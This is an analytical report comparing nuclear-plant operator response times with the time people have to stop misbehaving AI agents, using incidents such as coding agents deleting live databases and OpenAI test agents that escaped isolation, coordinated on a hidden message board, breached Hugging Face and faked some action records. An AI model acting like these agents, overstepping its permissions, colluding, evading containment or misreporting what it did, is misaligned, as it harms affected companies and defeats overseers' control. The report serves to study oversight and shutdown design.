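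The other case also involved Salem. After a leak, Salem 2's emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the operators must switch the pumps to another supply, which takes more than ten manual steps. A new procedure in 1996 assumed that they had 11.3 minutes to do this after a small leak. The switch was hardest if a particular valve failed to close automatically, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also ignored plausible operator errors. The NRC concluded that the owner lacked adequate evidence for the 11.3 minutes.

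The notice itself imposed no requirements, but it listed what NRC reviewers typically examine:

1. the specific actions required
2. harsh conditions in which people may have to carry them out
3. the routes people take to reach the equipment
4. the written procedures
5. the training and qualifications needed
6. any additional staff or equipment
7. the information that tells operators the action is needed and, later, that it worked
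8. whether they can recover from a mistake, and how long that takes
9. how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk

Only the eighth point is directly about time, but most of the others affect how long the action takes. A locked door on the route or a missing indicator can easily delay the operator more than a slow decision does.

The NRC also quoted two stricter rules. Its guidance on faulty equipment generally bars an owner from treating a broken automatic protection as working on the grounds that an operator could do the job instead. ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows an operator to perform an action only if a single mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design limits.

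### Whether to require more automation

Generic Issue B-17, a broader question open since 1978, was whether the NRC should set a time criterion for operator actions and require plants to automate those that failed it. The NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* records the staff's 1982 estimate.

The staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. By these figures, automation was a hundred times less likely to fail when action was urgent. In its later analysis of the Salem events, the NRC assumed a higher failure rate for operators, with a 10% chance that a manual trip would fail.

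The staff attributed 40% of total plant risk to operator error. They assumed that plants would automate half of the operators' urgent actions and a fifth of the later ones. This would reduce the public's combined radiation dose by 7,800 man-rem over the remaining life of all the plants. It would cost $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem avoided, so the staff gave the issue a medium priority.

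The estimated benefit may be too low. The staff's figures match a calculation that multiplies the risk from operator error by operators' share of all actions, which the staff put at 10% early on and 50% later. If the 40% already covers only the operators' own actions, multiplying by that share counts the same limitation twice. Without that multiplication, the benefit comes to about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times as much. The NRC acknowledged a far larger uncertainty, saying that a more specific analysis could have changed the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

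In 1995 the NRC staff proposed to settle the issue by endorsing the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, advised against it because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. According to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), that concern was still unresolved five years later. Lee and colleagues trace the standard's times to simulator measurements by the US power industry's research institute and the manufacturer Westinghouse, but the committee could not check those measurements.

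The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. It argued that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the concern. The committee agreed and also accepted the staff's view that further automation would not be worth its cost. Those plants already had automatic scram and many other automatic protections, so this judgement offers little support for leaving urgent actions to people in a system that has none.

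### Working out whether an action counts

The American and British approaches differ in their numbers, but both lead to much the same procedure.

Engineers find the time available by modeling how the fault develops and identifying the last moment at which the safety system can start and still prevent the harm. This time depends on the machine, not on how long the operators need. Prairie Island's owner got it wrong by assuming that the canal would survive.

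To find the time required, analysts estimate how long each stage of the response takes, including the time operators need to finish or drop what they were already doing. A cautious estimate uses the times of slow crews, such as the 95th percentile.

The time available for an operator's action must exceed the time the operator needs by a margin large enough to cover the errors in both estimates. ONR recommends checking whether a foreseeable delay would push the action past the deadline.

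To validate the result, the people who will be on duty carry out the task in real time, including a version in which something else has broken.

An industry white paper, with staff comments from the NRC (2008), proposed a method for crediting operators when a software fault disables the automatic protection during an accident. It assumed diagnosis would take hardly any time if at least two separate alarms sounded. The staff found this unrealistic because a software failure during an accident would set off many alarms and slow the operators down. They also questioned a plan to postpone validation until after the plant had its licence, and asked whether the trials would run in real time.

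The white paper also shows that US practice has no firm minimum of 30 minutes. It lists actions that existing plants credit in less than 15 minutes, including a manual reactor trip in some cases where the automatic trip has failed. In their comment, the NRC staff asked when the 15 minutes began.

### What an AI operations team may lack

Safety analyses can count on nuclear operators to act because of conditions that took decades to put in place. A licensed crew is awake in the control room at all hours. Engineers have worked out how each listed accident develops and which alarms it sets off. The operators have written procedures, know the first steps by heart and rehearse them in a simulator.

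A team running AI agents may meet none of the conditions for counting on an operator's action. The person on call may be alone and asleep, with no colleague to spot the problem first. An agent can misbehave in a way nobody has listed, so there may be no procedure to follow and no model of how much time is left. The same alert may mean an attack, a bug or a legitimate but unusual task. In the simulator, operators took several minutes to respond when there was that kind of ambiguity and several seconds when there was not. Frequent updates to the agent can make last year's drill a poor guide to the next incident.

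The 30-minute figure for British plants also does not apply to OpenAI. The plants must stay safe for about 30 minutes without human help, whereas safety may depend on OpenAI's staff during the 30 minutes they reportedly have to check an alert.

Some AI tasks do resemble the crane driver's. An engineer might reasonably be counted on to act within a minute or two if they are already watching a single agent, have one unmistakable alarm, and can always respond by stopping the agent without harm. The team would still have to demonstrate that time in unannounced drills with the people who will be on duty, because timing only its best engineer during office hours does not show how long a stop will take at three in the morning.

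## Estimating how long an AI system leaves before harm is done

An AI agent may go wrong in ways that nobody has modelled, but it can cause harm only through the tools and accounts it can reach, and its owner can list those. An estimate of the time available then takes three steps:

1. List the harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow.
2. Find the fastest one that nobody can undo.
3. Measure the time from the first sign of it that a monitor could see until the harm is complete.

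### Making the list

The agent's task is a poor guide to what belongs on the list. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send Railway a deletion command. A list based on what was stored on that machine would have included deleting the database, which a list based on the agent's task would probably have left out.

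Few agent actions are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* puts the share at 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, and gives an email to a customer as an example. Claude classified the calls one at a time, so the study would tend to miss harm from a combination of calls, such as deleting a backup and then the original. The low share is also a poor guide to how much time a particular agent leaves, because that depends on the worst action the agent can take, however rarely it takes it.

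Owners need to check whether an action is irreversible. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told the user that it could not undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. At PocketOS, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook another user's live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. An owner can find out in advance whether a deletion is reversible by deleting a test database and trying to restore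 it.

The third step depends on who or what is watching. At PocketOS, a monitor that read the agent's commands might have detected it opening the file with the token before it sent the deletion. A user who looked only when the agent stopped would have seen the deletion only afterwards. Claude Code works without stopping in stretches called turns. Half of them last about 45 seconds or less, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

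### Harm within seconds

An AI system can delete data, send a payment or leak a file with a single command. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane says an agent deleted his company's production data in nine seconds. Some of his customers then could not find the records of people who had arrived to pick up a car. Half the nuclear crews in the Oak Ridge simulator took more than nine seconds just to respond to a turbine trip.

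Payments can be just as quick. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer who writes as pashpashpash describes giving an agent a wallet containing $50,000, and says the loss involved neither a break-in nor a trick played on the agent. The reported loss was nine times the original deposit, so more money can leave a wallet than its owner put in.

To prevent harm this fast, something has to block the command before it runs, or the action has to take longer to become final.

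### Harm within minutes or hours

Harm that spreads from machine to machine leaves somewhat more time. During a security test in 2026, one of Anthropic's models built a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public library of Python code. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026), the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 also moved through a network.

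The best timings come from firms that investigate computer break-ins, mostly by human criminals. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest, whose figures appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026), both measure how long intruders take to move from the first machine to the next. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures how long they take to steal data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports data from Google's Mandiant on how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another.

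| From first access until | Typical time | Fastest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next machine | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Next machine | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Data theft | | 6 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Data theft | | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| Handover to a second group | 22 seconds (median) | | Mandiant |

All four firms sell security services and draw on their own casework, so their figures may not represent break-ins in general. The two average times for reaching the next machine are close, which is somewhat reassuring. The two fastest times for data theft differ so much that the firms probably mean different things by "fastest"; Palo Alto Networks refers to "the fastest cases" in the plural. A later report by CrowdStrike (2026) describes one group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

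The 22 seconds cover only the handover between the two groups, and the second group still has to do its damage afterwards. In 2022 the handover took more than eight hours, but the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat a routine malware alert as the first sign of a larger attack, which gives them more time but also more false alarms.

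A cautious estimate uses the fast cases, just as a cautious estimate of the time people need uses the slow crews. A team that needs 29 minutes to stop an intruder will be too late for any intruder who moves faster than that average. An AI agent may well be faster than the people in these figures. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, so its data mainly reflect human intruders using ordinary automation.

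### Harm over days or longer

Espionage causes harm gradually, since an intruder who stays can keep reading. Mandiant found that espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences. The median for all intrusions was 14 days.

An AI agent could do similar slow damage by, for example, mislabelling a small share of the records in a medical dataset. Most of the harm would come later, when researchers publish a result based on those records or a hospital acts on it. That could leave months, which is plenty of time for a person to investigate and stop the agent. A faster cutoff would help little, because the hard part is noticing the errors at all.

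### Why many agents leave less time

Suppose one agent does harm at a rate r, and its owner can bear a total loss L. The agent reaches that limit after a time L/r. If n agents go wrong in the same way at once, they do harm at about n times the rate and reach the limit in 1/n of the time. Some loss, L₀, may already have occurred when the first sign appears, so the time available is

T = (L − L₀) / (n × r)

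TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Ten agents each working at that rate would together delete that many in about ten seconds.

The factor of n assumes that all the agents fail together. This is plausible if they use the same model and instructions or have read the same malicious document. Similarly, Salem's two breakers both stuck because they shared a design and maintenance. If only one of twenty agents fails, the rate is still r. A shared bottleneck, such as a payment service with a request limit, can also keep the total below n times r.

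Suppose an online shop uses agents that answer customers and can issue refunds of up to $200, and the shop can bear a loss of $20,000. An agent that goes wrong could issue ten refunds a minute, paying out $2,000 a minute. A monitor that adds up the refunds from all the agents could detect the problem after $2,000 in wrongful payments. If one agent goes wrong, the time left to stop it is (20,000 − 2,000) / 2,000 = 9 minutes. If twenty go wrong at once, it is 18,000 / 40,000 of a minute, or 27 seconds.

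The result is worse if the shop monitors each agent separately. Each agent could pay out $2,000 before it looked unusual, so the twenty together could pay out $40,000, twice what the shop can afford to lose.

### Making the time longer

The shop could respond to the 27 seconds by building a cutoff that works faster than that. It could also limit what the agents can do, so that a person has time to stop them. Suppose that its slowest night-time drills take 20 minutes from the first sign until the refunds stop:

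| Arrangement | Most the agents can pay out | Time available | Is 20 minutes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty agents, no further limits | $40,000 a minute | 27 seconds | No |
| Refunds of at most $20 | $4,000 a minute | 4.5 minutes | No |
| Two refunds a minute for all agents together | $400 a minute | 45 minutes | Yes |
| $10,000 in any 24 hours for all agents together | $10,000 a day | About 24 hours | Yes |
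| A 24-hour hold on every refund | Nothing for the first 24 hours | Just over 24 hours | Yes |

**Permissions.** Taking away a permission removes an action from those the agent can take. After the 2025 deletion, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process did not make clear which kind to choose. A limit on permissions only works if the agent cannot find a broader token elsewhere. Some agents are still given too much access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the server that held the finished season.

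**Action rate.** CrowdStrike describes criminals who used stolen access to AI models to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At a limit of ten requests a second, they would have taken more than five and a half hours. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because with separate limits the total still grows with the number of agents. A limit can also hide the problem, since twenty agents held to two refunds a minute may be attempting many more. The monitor should therefore count blocked requests.

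A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody is watching. If the shop's $10,000 cap reset at midnight, however, agents that went wrong just before midnight could spend two days' allowance within a minute and reach the full $20,000. A cap on spending over any 24-hour period avoids this.

When the agent deleted PocketOS's data, Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. But the agent used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, and the API deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to the API. With that delay, Crane would have had time to undo the deletion, since he published his account of it the next day. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

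A delay has to apply to every route by which the agent can act, and people must be able to cancel the action while it waits. Even then, a delay does not always prevent an interruption to service. If a deleted database goes offline during the 48 hours, the data are safe, but the car rental firms cannot see their reservations until someone restores it.

These limits do not depend on detecting danger, so they still work when an alarm misses it. But they slow down legitimate work every day. The shop's customers wait a day for their refunds, and a product recall could use up the spending cap by mid-morning. The limits may still be better than a cutoff that must act correctly within 27 seconds. To limit a harm such as a data leak in this way, the owner would have to delay outgoing messages and transfers, which many businesses could not accept.

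### When the first sign comes after the harm

The starting time is the least certain part of the estimate. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations, including the PyPI case, to between April and July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified all three break-ins the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The models had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for released models.

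In that case, a monitor reading the records as the tests ran might have caught the signs much earlier. Other organisations also discover intrusions late. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation itself was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, and in the other 48% the first evidence came from outside. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the earliest signs had disappeared before anyone looked for them. CrowdStrike adds that malicious activity is harder to pick out as legitimate AI agents become more active.

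Better monitoring cannot help if the harmful command is the first sign of trouble. An owner should assume there is no time to stop any harm that takes a single command, unless a staged test shows that the monitor raises the alarm earlier. Removing the permission or delaying the action can still prevent such harm. If the shop monitored its twenty agents separately but held every refund for 24 hours, the agents could request $40,000 before anyone noticed, and the staff would still have almost a full day to cancel the payments.

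## Could people have stopped the OpenAI agents of July 2026 in time?

OpenAI's staff had two weeks to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June 2026, and the agents first took credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The staff who investigated the alarm advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with some safeguards off, to measure the most its models could do, and relied on isolated environments to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents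 stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research's edition of the same report adds that 533 agents were active on the board during the attack, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Most agents never found the board, but those that did tended to misbehave together, which leaves people the least time to stop them.

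The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that they used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the times of its alerts and decisions come only from the company.

### The clock

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event | Distance from the first theft |
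|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Over six weeks before |
| 27 June | Alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | Two weeks before |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software server, which goes down; OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 to 6 days before |
| 7 July | Tests resume | About 4 days before |
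| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 76 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain credentials from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours after |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters | A day after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | 8 days after |
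| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 8½ days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and starts wider containment | 9 days after |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the models involved | 12 to 18 days after |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that software manages as one). A company that first noticed them on that server would have had no more time than that to limit the damage. OpenAI had much longer, because the agents had revealed themselves on its own systems weeks earlier.

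### Where the time went

The 27 June alert came from a tool that detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an internal server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. Although the responders had correctly diagnosed much of the problem, they decided to let the test continue. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe networks, so the activity may have looked like part of the exercise.

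What some employees knew also failed to spread within the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. By then, OpenAI employees had come across the board at least twice.

On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security hole and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The repair had removed one way out. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and internet access were available, and its agents soon found new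 ways to get both. The Salem plant's operators had also restarted it after a shutdown without understanding what had gone wrong.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI did not connect that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

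| Stage | Measured from and to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | First theft at Hugging Face to the alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Notify, diagnose, decide | That alert to the first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Act | First runs being stopped to a full block on new ones | Up to 30 hours |
| Take effect | First runs being stopped to the last known copy of the models shut down | About 10 days |

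Detection took far longer than a manual shutdown would have. The system OpenAI later built stops a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. The agents also gained more access during the five and a half hours before anyone gave that instruction. By 14:43 on 19 July, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They had taken control of an underlying machine by 15:59 and created a new administrator account by 16:48. A shutdown half an hour after the alert would have come before all of these events.

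The last stage was slow too, because OpenAI had no single way to stop everything. On 20 July, responders shut down six groups of processes that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. The company stopped the training and use of models derived from the research model on 25 July, and found one more copy still running on 29 July. Keys and code left over from the earlier break-in were also a danger. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found and used them to regain administrator access.

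Stopping the runs would probably have ended most of the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended then. They think the agents' failure to find anything useful also contributed to the drop. Some agents continued and were still copying Hugging Face's source code on 13 July.

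### The rules OpenAI adopted

In its August report, OpenAI set out new rules for monitoring and response. One AI model reads another's written reasoning and its actions, and flags signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around security. What follows depends on how serious the alert is:

- OpenAI's goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring brings up a concern.
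- The most severe alerts, such as the crossing of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
- If the people paged cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

Under the expected pause, a test pauses when people are unsure whether an alarm is real. On 27 June, responders could let the test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to prove the alarm false to keep the test going, which they could hardly have done, because they had already found agents misusing a server.

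Even this rule, which lets OpenAI's staff take half an hour to evaluate, is looser than the one Salem's operators received after the failures of 1983. Those operators had to trip the reactor without evaluating first.

Under the two 30-minute limits in OpenAI's rules, an ordinary alert might take half an hour to reach someone, who could then spend another half hour checking it. Detecting the misbehavior takes additional time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks its most advanced training runs at the end of each turn of an agent's work and is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaved just after a check could therefore have about 90 minutes before anyone had to stop it. That time would be considerably shorter for a severe alert, which should page someone much sooner than the 30-minute goal.

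### Would the new monitoring have been early enough?

OpenAI claims that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company later tested the claim by replaying the recorded activity through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

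These figures don't fit the first escape in OpenAI's timeline. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, 76 hours before they first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers, so an alert half an hour after the escape would have come about three days before they had the credentials. The replay probably counts from another escape, on the night of 9 July. Either OpenAI does not regard the 8 July contact as an escape, or the monitors missed it.

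A replay is also an easy test. While investigating the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, they were tested on behaviour they had been prepared to catch, and the next incident may look different. Diario TI, a technology news site, points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

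The agents might also have fooled the monitors. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some faked records of actions, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The investigators also found that the agents were trying to trick the automatic scorer and showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning would therefore have had good evidence in this case, but it might not if an agent were trying to deceive it.

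An incident on 20 September is a better test because it happened live. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on the internet. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

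Detection and notification together took 15 minutes, compared with more than eight days in July. The alert was genuine, so nobody could have shown it to be false, and the new rules called for a pause after about half an hour. The run continued for about two hours past that point. Stan's account doesn't separate the time people spent deciding from the time lost to the failed automatic stop, so it is unclear which needed fixing more urgently.

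Even so, a response as slow as September's would have been fast enough in July. If the alert had come 30 hours before the breach and the stop two and a half hours after the alert, OpenAI would have had more than 27 hours to spare. But people would still have had to decide to stop the test. The responders of 27 June had almost two weeks and did not stop it, so an earlier alert would have helped little without the rule to pause when in doubt.

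### What half an hour allows

The same half hour looks much longer once agents are inside another company's systems. In July the agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. In 30 minutes it could check

30 × 60 / 5 = 360 times.

The agents ran code on 41 of these servers. If all 41 had been running the program, they could have checked for commands 14,760 times in the half hour when a responder was still verifying the alert. Both numbers are upper limits on the commands received, because a check often finds nothing new and an agent needs time to work out its next command. The agents took up to 13 hours to work their way up to administrative access, enough time for one server to make about 9,360 checks, so the half hour was roughly a twenty-sixth of the total.

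Some of the steps went faster than that average. The agents obtained their first credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and had posted them on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. From then on, hundreds of agents could use them. If the theft had set off the first alert, and detection and notification had taken 15 minutes, as in September, a responder would have started work at 04:53, 11 minutes before the credentials spread. A responder who used the full 30 minutes would have stopped the agents at 05:23, 19 minutes too late.

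OpenAI's 30 minutes is the longest that people may hesitate before acting. The British nuclear convention instead sets an initial period during which a safety analysis may not rely on people to act. Lengthening that period makes a plant safer, but lengthening OpenAI's limit gives an agent more time to do harm.

The nuclear test gives a different answer for each of the harms in July. With a warning 30 hours before the breach, an analyst could count on people to prevent the break-in, even after allowing the conventional half hour plus the two and a half hours that staff needed in September. With the first warning at 04:38, the credentials would have spread before the analyst could count on anyone to act. Only an automatic stop, or credentials that other agents couldn't use, could have prevented that.

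### What OpenAI had built by December 2026

OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it meant to automate shutdown decisions, which people still made at the time. Its letter, which the reply by Casar (2026) dates to 31 August, became public on 2 September. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the end goal as fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, with milder responses for lesser ones.

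Casar called the response insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs of the attack, and he objected that it had let the tests continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did pause its cyber tests after 5 July, but only until 7 July.

The failed stop of 20 September showed that OpenAI still could not reliably stop its models. The company paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that stops an AI model within 35 seconds").

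OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced that system in November. It covers the company's research work, including training and tests like ExploitGym, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it operates:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
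3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to end it.
5. Control Room refuses all further requests under that number, and the model produces nothing more for the job.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly keeps recent permissions in memory to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to remove the delay. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output for research jobs. In November this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

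A monitor can therefore start a shutdown without waiting for a person, which is an automatic trip. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether monitors routinely stop jobs or whether severe alerts still wait for someone to answer a page.

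The July program checked for commands every five seconds. If the monitors do act alone, it could make only seven checks in the 35 seconds, compared with 360 in the half hour given to a responder. Detection would then be the slowest stage, since in September it took 12 minutes, long enough for 144 checks. Control Room also stops only the model, and CIOL points out that the rest of a research job can keep running after the model's output ends. In July, the program on Hugging Face's servers would have kept checking for commands and carrying out any the agents had already left, and the stolen credentials would have remained valid until Hugging Face replaced them.

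## What automatic cutoffs did in financial markets

Financial markets have the longest record of stopping software that acts faster than people. US stock exchanges adopted their first rules for halting the whole market in 1988, and computers have since taken over much of the buying and selling. Some cutoffs have worked well, but others have made the problem worse. In one of the costliest failures, a company had no automatic cutoff on the program that went wrong.

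### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that no customer had asked for. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

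The program was a router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the signal started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not tested Power Peg again. The server therefore kept sending orders, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

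The first sign came at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending a group of employees automatic e-mails, 97 in all, that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. There was plenty of time to respond, but the response failed at the second stage, notification.

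After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, a total of $6.65 billion. At an average of $2.5 million a second, the positions would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. A cutoff tied to the limit could have stopped the router almost at once if it had counted the trades promptly.

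People could also have limited the damage. If the positions grew steadily, disconnecting the router five minutes after the opening would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions, a ninth of the final total. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Employees looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and it was harder to find because the account mixed trades from several sources. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

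Nobody would have needed to understand the fault to disconnect the router. Knight had set some of one trading group's strategies to shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but it had not done the same for the router.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in the event now called the flash crash. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The E-Mini trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which CME Group owns.

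Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME Group testified that the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. According to another CME account, published by the SEC, the last 6 points of that fall took 5 milliseconds, as stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts.

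The exchange's software detects this kind of cascade and pauses trading when the next stop-loss orders would carry the price outside a preset range, which for the E-Mini was 6 points in either direction. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, the pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. It lasted five seconds. The staff's final report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), found that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, and that prices stabilised once trading resumed.

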